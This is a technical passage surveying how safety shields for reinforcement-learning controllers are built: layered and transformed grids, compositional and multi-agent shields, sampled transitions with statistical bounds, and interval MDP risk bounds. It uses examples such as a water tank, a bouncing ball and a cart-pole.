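The layered grids of Hsu and colleagues, in which each layer has cells and control periods twice as large as those of the next finer one, are a way of mixing cell sizes. It would be simpler to put large and small cells into one game, but that game would need a single control period. With different periods, each layer is a sound abstraction of the concrete system, but a coarse layer is generally not a sound abstraction of a finer one. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, Hsu and colleagues therefore solve the layers separately and let them share only a set of states V, stored as cells of the finest grid. V starts as the safe set, and each round has three steps:

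1. In the coarsest layer, keep every cell inside V that has an action leading only into V when the agent holds it for that layer's period.
2. In each finer layer in turn, do the same for the parts of V that no coarser layer has kept. Compute transitions only for the cells this requires.
3. After the finest layer, remove from V whatever no layer has kept. If there is nothing to remove, stop. Otherwise, start another round with the smaller V.

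In the small tank example, suppose the fine layer has cells of width 1 and a period of one second, and the coarse layer has cells of width 2 and a period of two seconds. Filling for two seconds from [2, 4) leads to [3.4, 6.6), which is safe, and draining for two seconds from [6, 8) leads to the same range. From [4, 6), two seconds of filling can reach 8.6 and two seconds of draining can reach 1.4, so the algorithm can't keep this cell in the coarse layer. The algorithm then examines only [4, 5) and [5, 6) in the fine layer, where one second of either action is safe. It has now kept every part of V, and it stops after computing transitions for 10 pairs of cell and action, compared with 12 for the fine grid alone.

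The coarse layer alone would have no shield. Once [4, 6) is removed from its winning region, the other two cells must be removed too, because their safe actions can lead there. An earlier algorithm by the same group solved each layer completely before moving to the next, so it used large cells only where they formed a safe region by themselves. On a system that circles the origin, the newer algorithm covered almost the whole winning region with the largest cells and ran twice as fast.

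When the algorithm stops, every state in V lies in a cell, in some layer, with an action that returns the system to V by the next decision. The safety proof relies only on this property and on successor sets that are sound for each layer's own period. The final V also contains every cell that would be winning if the finest grid were used alone.

A shield built this way can still leave the agent less freedom. In the example, a tank at 3.9 has to fill for two seconds, although after one second its level would be at least 4.6 and either action would be safe. The shield could also offer the fine layer's actions there, but computing them would take as much computation as this method saves.

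The savings come from computing transitions on demand. For safety alone, Hsu and colleagues note in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* that computing all layers in advance is always slower than using the finest grid alone. On a harder task, in which a vehicle must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, the finest grid took 3,408 seconds, three layers computed in advance took 2,701, and three layers computed on demand took 609. The advantage shrinks as obstacles fill the space. With 20 obstacles, the on-demand algorithm explored the whole finest layer and was slightly slower than computing everything in advance.

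For pure safety, they tested the on-demand algorithm on a voltage converter whose safe set contains 640,000 of the finest cells. With six layers, the two coarsest covered most of the safe set, and the algorithm was much faster than using a single grid. It worked with up to seven layers, while the earlier algorithm found no winning region with more than four.

### Changing the coordinates

Smaller cells don't help with the frictionless oscillator from the previous section, because the system stays at a constant distance from the centre while a rectangular cell contains states at many distances. In their work on state-space transformations, Brorholt and colleagues put the grid on other variables, which for the oscillator are the polar coordinates, angle and radius.

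Let f be the function that converts a state to the new coordinates, and let f⁻¹(C) be the set of all concrete states that f sends into cell C. The successors of C under action a are then

f(F(f⁻¹(C), a))

The program maps the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the original dynamics for one period and maps the result forward. Every cell that the result touches is a successor. For example, the cell with angles from 0 to 0.1 radians and radii from 1 to 1.1 is a segment of a ring in the original coordinates. One period turns it clockwise by 1.2 radians, so the result has angles from −1.2 to −1.1 and the same radii. No cell can reach a different range of radii, so a cell clear of the obstacle stays clear of it, and the first round of the iteration removes nothing.

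The shield remains sound because each set f⁻¹(C) is a cell with curved sides in the original state space. Suppose the current state x lies in f⁻¹(C) and the agent takes action a. Any successor x′ belongs to F(f⁻¹(C), a), so the cell containing f(x′) is on the list of successors. This is the successor condition of a feedback refinement relation, and the earlier safety proof applies unchanged. At run time, the shield computes f(x) and looks up its cell, so the agent can keep learning in the original coordinates.

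A cell C can soundly be labelled safe only if every state in f⁻¹(C) is safe. The theorem of Brorholt and colleagues instead labels C safe if it lies inside f(S), the image of the safe set. This works if f never sends two states to the same point, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a modeller describes the small tank only by its distance from level 4. The safe levels [2, 8) have distances from 0 up to 4, so the cell of distances [2, 3) lies inside f(S). But that cell contains both level 6.5, which is safe, and level 1.5, which is not. The paper does recommend one-to-one transformations, but its stated reason is that mapping back is less precise without them.

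Numerical bounds can also undo the benefit. If a program encloses the ring segment above in an upright box before applying the dynamics, the box contains radii from 0.995 to 1.105 and so overlaps the neighbouring cells on both sides. For a proof, it is better to write the differential equations in the new coordinates. The oscillator's radius then changes at a rate of 0 and its angle at a rate of −1, so a growth bound is exact.

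### Three transformed systems

Brorholt and colleagues tested the idea on three systems. They again estimated the transitions by simulation, so these shields come without a proof.

| System | New variables | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle, radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
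| Cart-pole | angle, shifted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The satellite must avoid several round obstacles, only one of which is at the centre. Polar coordinates remove the large area around the central obstacle that the original shield wrongly marked as unsafe. Each of the other obstacles has a tail-shaped region behind it where the satellite can no longer continue ahead. These tails still need small cells, which limits how much the transformation reduces the number of cells.

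For the ball, the new variable is its mechanical energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2, where p is the height and v the velocity. It changes only when the ball bounces or the agent hits it. A ball 0.3 metres up and falling at 6 metres per second has an energy of 20.9. A bounce multiplies the energy by 0.72 to 0.94, leaving between 15.1 and 19.7. If energy cells are 4 wide and velocity cells are 1 wide, this ball can reach only three cells in the next period.

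The choice of second variable also matters. When energy was paired with height instead of velocity, every cell came out unsafe, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful conserved quantity for the cart-pole, so they derived a transformation from the failed 20 × 20 grid described earlier, stopping the iteration after three rounds. For each angle θ, they took the midpoint between the upper and lower boundaries of the region where the agent has a free choice, and they fitted a cubic polynomial to these midpoints:

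p(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ

The new variable is ω − p(θ), where ω is the angular velocity. This straightens the slanted boundaries, and a grid of 400 cells then gives a shield. If p fits poorly, the shield could be too strict but not unsafe, because subtracting any function of θ from ω is a one-to-one change of coordinates.

The next table adds the transformed shields to the comparison of agents' performance. All agents were trained in the original coordinates. The scores are rewards for the satellite, hits for the ball and penalties for the cart.

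| System | No shield | Original shield | Transformed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | 39.9 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| Cart-pole (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The transformed shield gave the best result in every case. Neither shield allows everything the other does, so these results can't be explained simply by the transformed shield allowing more. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that plots of the two shields looked similar. The satellite's gain is large and is consistent with removing the area around the centre that was wrongly marked unsafe. The other differences are harder to interpret. When the agents trained in the transformed coordinates instead, the ball needed 39.1 hits both without a shield and with the transformed one, and the cart's penalty was zero in all three cases.

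Transformations seem to be the easiest improvement when the modeller knows a quantity that the motion conserves. Otherwise, finding good coordinates still relies on skill and judgement. Brorholt and colleagues hope to turn their cart-pole procedure into a general method.

### Splitting the system into smaller models

The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with layers or new coordinates. To prevent this, the modeller has to avoid building one model of the whole system. In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, Meyer and colleagues divide the variables and inputs among several subsystems. Each subsystem controls its own variables and may also track some that others control, so the models can overlap.

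The example is a building whose rooms form a ring. Each room has a heater, and its temperature depends on the rooms on either side. The model for one room tracks the temperatures of that room and its two neighbours but controls only that room's heater. It assumes that the other heaters can take any setting and that every temperature it doesn't track is somewhere in its safe range. A combination of heater settings is allowed if each room's shield allows the setting for its own heater.

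Although each room's safety depends on the others being safe, the argument is not circular, because each shield relies on the other rooms being within their ranges now to guarantee that its own room will be within range at the next decision. If all rooms are within range now, they will therefore all be within range at the next decision, and the same reasoning applies from there. The argument requires an initial state in which every temperature is in range and every local shield has an allowed action.

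The price is precision, since the environment can choose the untracked temperatures and the other heaters' settings as badly as possible. In a building with four rooms and 20 temperature intervals per room, the three approaches gave these results:

| Model | Winning cells out of 160,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One model of all four rooms | 145,180 | 18,339 s |
| One model per room, tracking its neighbours | 143,480 | 3.84 s |
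| One model per room, tracking only itself | none | 0.44 s |

Tracking the neighbours loses about 1 per cent of the winning cells and cuts the time from five hours to four seconds. The last row fails because no heater setting chosen without knowing the neighbours' temperatures can keep one of the rooms within its range. That room must stay between 20 and 22 degrees, while one neighbour may be anywhere from 20 to 23 and the other from 17 to 22. Each neighbour's temperature enters the room's next temperature with a weight of 0.45, so together they can shift it by 0.45 × (3 + 5) = 3.6 degrees, which is more than the 2 degrees allowed.

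Overlap doesn't make up for a coarse grid. With five intervals per room, 525 of 625 cells are winning in the full model, but none are winning with the overlapping models. With ten intervals per room in a 20-room building, the computation with overlapping models took three seconds and found the entire safe set winning. A full model of that building would need 10²⁰ cells.

### Shields for several agents

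When each subsystem has its own agent and the agents cannot communicate, each shield can use only what its own agent observes. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) study a line of cars that must avoid colliding and stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front. The environment drives the first car, and each car behind it observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them.

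For ten cars, the full state has ten speeds and nine distances, so even ten intervals per variable give 10¹⁹ cells. Nine separate shields with three variables each need 9,000 cells in total. At first, however, only the last car has a shield, because the others can't stop the car behind from hitting them. A collision brings both cars to a standstill, and the car that was hit can no longer control its distance to the car in front.

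The solution is to compute each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it. The last car's shield needs no such assumption because nothing follows that car. It guarantees that the last car won't hit the car ahead, whose shield can then rely on this guarantee, and so on up the line. The reasoning isn't circular because each shield relies only on guarantees established earlier in the chain. The agents can train in the same order. In the paper's case studies, this approach reduced the computation from hours to seconds, but the user has to supply the guarantees.

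Some problems have no natural order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. A shield with access to both choices can allow the other three combinations. Independent shields that assume nothing about the other agent must forbid both agents from choosing 1, which leaves only (0, 0). If the team's reward is highest at (1, 0), the independent shields rule out the best safe behaviour.

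If agent 2's shield commits to always enforcing 0, agent 1 may choose freely and the team can play (1, 0), but (0, 1) is forbidden. Two independent lists of allowed actions cannot permit all three safe combinations, because they would then also permit (1, 1), which is unsafe. Without communication, the shields must therefore forbid at least one safe combination, and the designer can only choose which.

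Promises can also be empty if they are stated carelessly. Suppose each agent promises to prevent an accident provided the other does. If both choose 1, an accident happens, yet neither has broken its promise, because each promise's condition was false. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by relying on the order of time, and Brorholt and colleagues by relying on the order of the agents.

Adalat and colleagues instead check all the promises together. They write one temporal-logic rule for each agent, such as "agent 2 always chooses 0", and require that the rules together imply the overall safety rule. A program turns each rule into an automaton that detects violations and combines these automata with the model of the environment. It then searches for a list of allowed actions for each agent such that every combination of actions from these lists keeps all the rules satisfied. Agents may rely on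 each other's promises only after this joint check succeeds, so mutual dependence is harmless. During training, a separate algorithm selects among the certified sets of rules to increase the team's reward.

This recovers good joint behaviour, but unlike the chain of cars, it doesn't shrink the model, because the check runs on a model of the whole environment. Adalat and colleagues also assume that the finite model is exact for their problem, which a grid over a continuous system rarely is. An over-approximation should preserve safety, but it could rule out the best joint behaviour again.

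### Cells that are not boxes

Instead of boxes, an abstraction can use the curved cells that a transformation produces. A linear change of variables gives slanted cells that still fill the space without overlapping. Brorholt and colleagues also point to recent work with ellipsoids, which let a program compute cells only where they are needed.

Ellipsoids suit linear systems because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, but usually turns an upright box into a slanted shape. But ellipsoids can't cover a space without overlapping, so a shield without memory has to count many more successors, as in the comparison by Calbert and colleagues described earlier.

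### Merging cells afterwards

Even when a fine grid is affordable to compute, the finished shield may be too large for the small processor inside a machine. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so a program can merge them once the game is solved. In their paper on Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues present an algorithm that does this. It starts from one cell and tries to extend it in each direction, accepting an extension only under three conditions:

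- All cells in the enlarged box allow the same actions.
- The box doesn't overlap one that the algorithm has already finished.
- Whatever remains of any region it cuts into is still a single box.

The last condition keeps the number of regions from growing. The program stores the result as a decision tree, which finds the allowed actions by comparing one variable at a time with a fixed number. The algorithm reduced the bouncing ball's shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds, and a voltage converter's shield from 136,800 cells to 571 regions. It is greedy, so it may miss the smallest possible tree.

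Merging works well with a transformation. Coshy took five seconds to compute a shield for the ball using 1,300 cells over energy, velocity and mode, and merging reduced these cells to 79 regions.

The merged shield allows exactly the same actions in every state as the original, so it keeps any guarantees the original had but also blocks any safe actions the original blocked. Merging doesn't reduce the computation needed for synthesis, because the program has to solve the full grid first. Many other tools that turn controllers into decision trees only approximate the original table, which is risky for a shield because a single wrongly added action can lead out of the winning region.

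## Estimating transitions by simulation

Several of the shields described so far have no proof of safety because their transitions come from simulation. Brorholt and colleagues introduced this way of building shields in their 2023 paper on hybrid systems. They call it the barbaric method, a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell and action, the program does the following:

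1. It picks n evenly spaced values along each of the cell's k dimensions, which gives nᵏ states.
2. It simulates the system from each of these states for one control period.
3. It records every cell in which a simulation ends as a successor.

In Coshy, neighbouring samples are γ/(n − 1) apart, where γ is the cell's width. The samples run from the lower edge to the upper edge, but the tool moves the topmost ones down slightly because the upper edge belongs to the next cell. With n = 3, the samples for the tank's cell [4, 5) are 4, 4.5 and a number just below 5.

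This method needs only a simulator, so it also works for systems with jumps, trigonometric functions or calls to external code, where rigorous bounds may be slow or unavailable. But it can miss transitions. For example, if x lies in [0, 1) and the next state is 3x, the true successors are the cells [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3). With n = 2, the simulations end at 0 and just below 3, so the program misses the middle cell. If that cell is losing, the shield may permit an unsafe action.

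The recorded transitions therefore under-approximate the environment, and the theorem that carries safety over to the concrete system no longer applies. Missing transitions only take moves away from the opponent, so a sampled shield allows everything a sound shield on the same grid would allow, and perhaps more. If the start state is losing even in the sampled game, no rigorous method can produce a shield for it on that grid. A modeller can check this quickly before starting a long computation.

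### The 2023 experiments

Brorholt and colleagues compared sampling with the reachability tool JuliaReach on the bouncing ball. They tested each sampled shield in a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random.

| Cell width | Source of transitions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | n = 2 | 17 min | no unsafe run |
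| 0.01 | n = 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | n = 16 | 57 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach | 41 h | sound by construction |

With n = 4, sampling was about 130 times faster than JuliaReach on the same grid. The two methods produced similar shields, though JuliaReach's was slightly stricter. The shield from exact transitions must lie between them, so the sampled shield can differ from it only where the two methods disagree.

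Brorholt and colleagues also measured directly how many transitions the method misses. They drew 100 million random states of the ball, took a random action in each and checked whether the program had recorded the resulting transition. With n = 3 and cells at most 1 wide, it had recorded more than 99 per cent of them. Adding samples helped more than shrinking the cells. However, a two-minute run contains 1,200 decisions, so at 99 per cent accuracy it could still include a dozen unrecorded transitions, which are harmless only if they lead to winning cells.

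The voltage converter result is more troubling. On the coarsest grid, with cells 0.05 wide, sampling n = 2 points per dimension gave a shield, but with n = 3 and n = 4 the start state was losing. The first shield therefore existed only because n = 2 had missed some transitions, yet it had no violations in a million episodes.

That shield may still be safe. The opponent in the abstract game can chain real transitions into a path that no trajectory follows, as it did for the oscillator. In that case, the missed transitions happened to compensate for the coarse grid. But the random agent may also have missed dangerous runs, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. With cells 0.02 wide, all three sample sizes gave a shield.

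### What a clean test shows

If N independent runs contain no violation, the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a violation is about 5.3/N. For a million runs, this is 5.3 in a million, which gives a lower bound of about 99.9995 per cent on the probability that a run is safe. Brorholt and colleagues give this figure for all their systems except the ball, for which they give 99.9999 per cent. A million runs without a violation don't support that higher figure.

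Even a bound of 5.3 violations per million episodes may be too high. A machine that runs continuously completes 262,800 two-minute episodes a year, so the bound allows about 1.4 violations a year.

The interval also applies only to the agent tested. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and might not challenge the shield. But a random agent is not the worst case. Suppose a violation requires 25 particular choices in a row, each between two actions. A random agent makes them about once in 34 million attempts, so a test of a million episodes with one attempt each would have a 97 per cent chance of missing the violation. An agent rewarded for this sequence may learn to perform it every time.

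This could matter for the ball, because a random agent hits it more often than necessary, which adds energy and tends to keep it away from danger. An agent that hits sparingly lets the ball lose energy until it is near the limit of what the shield allows, where a missing transition is more likely to matter.

How an agent trains can also change its behaviour. In a task where a car follows another as closely as possible, Brorholt and colleagues found an average cost of 6,912 for agents that trained under the shield and 11,371 for agents that got the shield only after training. A test that found no safety violations in one kind of agent would therefore be little evidence about the other.

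The result also depends on where the runs start. In the ball model, the ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 metres up, so the test provides little evidence about a ball thrown downwards. Finally, the same simulator is used to build and test the shield. If it underestimates how much speed the ball loses in a bounce, the shield will be based on that error and the test can't reveal it.

### Random outcomes in Coshy

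If an action has a random outcome, sampling only the starting states is not enough. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues either treated each random quantity as another dimension to sample or used its worst value, such as the strongest damping of the ball. Using the worst value alone is justified only if milder values never leave the agent worse off. They had to set up this sampling by hand for each model.

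Brorholt and colleagues found this hard to automate for Coshy in 2025, because Uppaal models can contain many forms of randomness. Coshy instead lets the simulator draw random outcomes and repeats the simulation m times from each sampled state. This works for any distribution the simulator can draw from, including unbounded ones. It also handles irregular decision times, because each simulation runs until the agent's next choice. In one variant of the ball model, the time between decisions varies randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, and Coshy produces a slightly different shield.

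But the program can miss a successor by chance. Suppose the disturbance in the small tank is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, and the program samples the cell [6, 7) at its two ends. Filling from just below 7 carries the level past 8 in about half of all draws, while filling from 6 never does. The program therefore has an even chance of wrongly allowing the agent to fill the tank from this cell when m = 1, and about a one-in-a-million chance when m = 20.

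Observing rarer outcomes takes many more simulations. The probability that m simulations from the same state all miss an outcome of probability p is (1 − p)ᵐ. For a 1 per cent outcome and m = 20, this is 82 per cent. Two runs of the tool on the same model can therefore produce different shields.

Coshy also uses samples to decide which cells are safe. It counts a cell as safe if all its samples are safe, so it can miss a small unsafe region between them. For the ball, this check is exact because the mode alone determines whether the cell is safe.

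Brorholt and colleagues used m = 1 for the ball and for a water tank without randomness, and m = 20 for the converter and a random walk. The converter took 1,430 seconds, over six times as long as the ball, although its grid has a tenth as many cells. They found no violation in 10,000 shielded runs of any of the four systems, which supports a safety probability of at least 99.947 per cent (their results table has 99.47, apparently a misprint). Without a shield, an agent trained only to avoid hitting the ball never hit it, and all 10,000 of its runs were unsafe. With the shield, a trained agent stayed safe and averaged 34.6 hits in two minutes.

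### Covering the gaps between samples

A bound on how quickly trajectories spread apart can make sampling sound again. Let L again be a Lipschitz constant that limits the factor by which one control period can increase the distance between two states, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. If a cell has width γ in every dimension, each of its states is at most γ/(2(n − 1)) from a sample. Without disturbances, every possible end state is therefore within

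Lγ/(2(n − 1))

of a simulated one. The program draws a box with this half-width around each simulated end state and records every cell that a box touches. If there are disturbances, it adds a bound on their effect to the half-width. The result is an over-approximation for any n ≥ 2, and the safety proof applies again. More samples only make it more precise.

For the small tank, L is 1. With n = 3 and cells of width 1, each box has a half-width of 0.25 plus 0.3 for the disturbance, or 0.55. Filling from [4, 5) without disturbance ends at 5, 5.5 and just below 6, so the boxes cover levels from 4.45 to 6.55. The exact range is 4.7 to 6.3, but both ranges overlap the same three cells. This is also true for every other cell and for draining, so the shield is the same as the exact one.

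Samples at the edges of a cell are good for finding extreme successors, but half of each outer box extends beyond the states reachable from the cell. If the program instead divides the cell into n equal parts and samples their centres, the half-width falls to Lγ/(2n) and the range computed for the tank is exact. The growth bound described earlier uses the same method, with a single sample at the centre and a matrix in place of L.

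This repair doesn't work for the bouncing ball as it stands, because no finite L holds for two balls that start almost level when only one of them bounces within the period. The program must again treat the two cases separately. Restoring the proof therefore loses part of the method's main advantage, which is that it works with any simulator.

The equations may be unknown, as long as an upper bound on L is available. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) combines such a bound with noisy observations of states, actions and next states. It divides cells into smaller pieces to tighten the resulting sets, then estimates transition probabilities from those sets.

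### Random samples and stated confidence

Without L, random samples can still provide a statistical guarantee. The scenario approach fits something to N independent random samples, such as the smallest interval that contains them all, and bounds the risk that a new sample won't fit. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, choose N so that

Σᵢ₌₀^(q−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

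Here q is the number of quantities the program fits, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The risk is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β.

The small tank has 12 pairs of safe cell and action. For each pair, the program fits the two ends of an interval, so q is 2. Suppose we want a risk of at most 1 per cent for every pair, with a total chance of error of one in a million. Each pair then gets β = 10⁻⁶/12, and the formula requires about 1,920 simulations per pair, or about 23,000 in all. The samples must be random, because the formula doesn't apply to evenly spaced points.

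*Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that computes bounds of this kind. It uses a newer version of the bound, which depends on how many samples determine the answer. For the smallest interval containing 100 points, only the two outermost matter, and the risk is at most 20.9 per cent, with a one-in-a-million chance that this bound is wrong. The tool also fitted a growth bound to 3,127 simulated vehicle trajectories, all from one cube of states and with one fixed input, and the risk was at most 1.03 per cent.

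Such a risk is small for one step but not for a long run. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, applied this kind of guarantee to a ship that had two minutes to reach its dock. They record the cells reached from M random states in each cell, where

M ≥ (1/μ)(nₓ ln 2 + ln(nₓnᵤ/δ))

Here nₓ is the number of cells, nᵤ the number of actions, μ the allowed risk per step and δ the chance that any cell-action pair exceeds it. With 3,375 cells, 64 actions, μ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, M is 23,655 samples for each pair. Building the model took 18 hours. Most of M comes from the term nₓ ln 2, which allows for every possible set of successor cells. If the modeller knew in advance which 20 cells each pair could reach, about 400 samples per pair would be enough.

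Devonport and colleagues state that the guarantee for m steps is (1 − μ)ᵐ. The ship makes a decision every five seconds, or 24 times in its two minutes, so with μ = 0.1 the guarantee is 0.9²⁴, only about 8 per cent.

Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* that even this figure is not justified, because the bound applies to states drawn at random from a cell, while a running system arrives wherever its dynamics take it. Their earlier paper, *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022), gives an example in which every trajectory from one cell enters the same small corner of another and then becomes unsafe. Random samples from the second cell rarely land in that corner, so they make the unsafe outcome look unlikely even though it is certain for those trajectories.

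In another of their examples, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that halves at every step until it is at most λ, then jumps back to the upper half of the range. If λ is 0.001, only one random state in 1,000 makes the jump on its first step. A sample of 1,000 states contains no such state 37 per cent of the time, even though every run makes the jump within 11 steps.

The 2024 paper avoids this problem by sampling whole trajectories. Its guarantee then covers new runs of the same length, and extending it to longer runs requires further assumptions about the dynamics.

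### From most states to all states

A shield needs successor sets that hold for every state in a cell. Kazemi and colleagues get them by combining the scenario bound with a Lipschitz constant L. If the states that violate the fitted bound have a total probability of at most ε, they can't fill a region with a higher probability. Every violating state therefore has a state nearby that satisfies the bound, and L limits the distance between their successors. Adding a large enough margin to the fitted bound covers this distance.

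For the small tank, each simulation draws a random level from a cell of width 1 and a random disturbance from a range of width 0.6. A box that spans a tenth of each range has a probability of 1 per cent, so every violating combination has a satisfying one within about 0.1 in level and about 0.06 in disturbance. Their end levels differ by at most 0.16, so widening each fitted interval by slightly more than 0.16 on both sides covers every possible successor. When the agent fills from [4, 5), the widened interval extends at most from just below 4.54 to just above 6.46, which still touches only the correct three cells. The 23,000 simulations therefore give the same shield as the exact calculation, with at most a one-in-a-million chance that the abstraction is unsound.

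This risk doesn't accumulate over time, because the abstraction's soundness is fixed once the program has built it. If the abstraction is sound, the safety proof covers every agent and runs of any length.

Shrinking the margin takes many more samples in higher dimensions. With three state variables and a disturbance on each, halving it requires an ε 64 times smaller, and so about 64 times as many samples. Without disturbances, the factor is 8.

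The method also needs L, which Kazemi and colleagues estimate from data. They simulate many pairs of nearby states, record the largest ratio of final to initial distance in each batch, fit a probability distribution with an upper limit to these maxima, and use that limit as their estimate of L. If the estimate is too low, the margin may be too small and the stated confidence may not hold. A modeller who has equations can avoid this risk by deriving L from them, but can then usually compute a growth bound without random samples.

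## Abstractions that keep probabilities

The safety game records which successors are possible but not how likely they are. This works when disturbances are bounded, but engineers often model noise with a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which gives some probability to arbitrarily large deviations. If the small tank's disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, the level can jump from any cell to any other in one step. Every action in every cell can then lead to an unsafe cell, so the first round of the iteration removes all six safe cells.

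The modeller could ignore disturbances larger than 1 in either direction, which occur with a probability of about 0.09 per cent per step. The game then gives the same shield as before, but the probability that a run of 1,000 decisions stays safe is only guaranteed to be at least 42 per cent, because this calculation counts every large disturbance as a violation, even in the middle of the tank. The modeller can do better by keeping the probabilities in the model and requiring the total risk of a violation to stay below a threshold.

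### Probability intervals between cells

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action determine a probability distribution over next states. On a grid, the probability of reaching cell C′ from cell C also depends on where in C the system is. The abstraction therefore stores the lowest and highest values:

P̌(C, a, C′) = inf Pr(x′ ∈ C′ | x, a) and P̂(C, a, C′) = sup Pr(x′ ∈ C′ | x, a), over all x in C

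A model with such intervals is an interval MDP. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which allows any set of distributions for each state and action. Draining the tank from [4, 5) gives these intervals:

| New level | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | almost 0 | 0.0004 |
| [2, 3) | 0.0004 | 0.4996 |
| [3, 4) | 0.4996 | 0.9044 |
| [4, 5) | 0.0004 | 0.4996 |
| 5 or above | almost 0 | 0.0004 |

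From 4, the tank's level falls below 2 only if the noise is more than 3.3 standard deviations below its mean. From just below 5, this requires noise at least 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹.

The opponent, usually called nature, may pick any distribution that lies within the intervals and sums to 1. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) lets nature choose any valid transition matrix between a lower and an upper matrix, with a new choice at every step. Meng and Liu use one such pair of matrices for each action.

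Exact intervals can be hard to compute. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) divides the noise into pieces of known probability and bounds the set of states each piece can lead to from a given cell. A piece's probability counts towards the upper bound for reaching a cell C′ if this set touches C′, and towards the lower bound only if the set lies entirely inside C′. If the modeller puts a dividing line at −0.9 instead of −1, the upper bound on the tank's probability of landing below 2 is 0.00135, three times the exact value.

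Separate intervals also allow combinations of probabilities that no state produces. If the tank's level had to stay below 5 as well, the intervals would allow a 0.0004 chance of running dry together with a 0.0004 chance of overflowing, although the two chances never add up to more than 0.0004 at any level. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces this error by also bounding the probability of reaching groups of cells, which gives tighter results on the same partition.

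### The robust Bellman recursion

Let Vₖ(C) be a bound on the risk of reaching an unsafe cell within k steps from C. V is always 1 for an unsafe cell, and V₀ is 0 for a safe one. For safe cells, the next value is

Vₖ₊₁(C) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(C′) Vₖ(C′)

Here the agent picks the action a, and nature picks a distribution p from those allowed for C and a. Nature's best choice is easy to find by giving every cell its lowest probability, then adding as much as possible to the cells with the highest Vₖ until the total is 1.

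Induction on k shows that the result is an upper bound on the true risk. Assume that, for every cell C′, the agent can keep its risk over k steps at or below Vₖ(C′) from every state in C′. From a state x in C, the agent takes the minimising action. The true probabilities of reaching each cell lie within the intervals, so they are among the distributions over which the formula maximises. The true risk over k + 1 steps is therefore at most that maximum.

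For the tank, the safest strategy is to fill below 5 and drain from 5 upwards. The bound then grows by only about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step from any of the four middle cells, because the tank usually fails only after two unlikely disturbances in close succession. Over 1,000 steps, the risk under this strategy is at most about 0.04 per cent, whereas the earlier figure of 42 per cent applies to any agent that follows the shield.

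Over a million steps, the bound reaches 31 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of steps grows. The tank's true risk of failure also approaches 100 per cent, because even in the best position it has a probability of about 10⁻²³ of failing at each step. A system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if its risk per step can fall towards zero, for example because it can reach a state from which it cannot fail.

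The two kinds of horizon also need different computations. For N steps, N rounds of the recursion are enough, but the best action can depend on how many steps remain. For unlimited time, stopping the recursion early gives a number that is too low. A safe bound β must instead not increase in any cell when one more round is applied to it. Every β that meets this condition is at least as large as the true unlimited-time risk.

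### Why a list of safe actions is not enough

Once some risk is acceptable, whether an action is safe depends on what the agent would do in other states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows this with a five-state example. The system moves to one of two states with equal probability. In each, one action is harmless and the other leads to disaster, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. The agent can take the bad action in one of these two states and stay within the limit, but taking it in both makes disaster certain.

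When the system reaches the first state, a shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the bad action may therefore interfere with a safe agent, while allowing it in both states would fail to stop an unsafe one. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with every safe agent. With a limit of 0, the ordinary shield does both.

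They assume a finite MDP with exactly known probabilities and propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path not taken. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments it was about as strict as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

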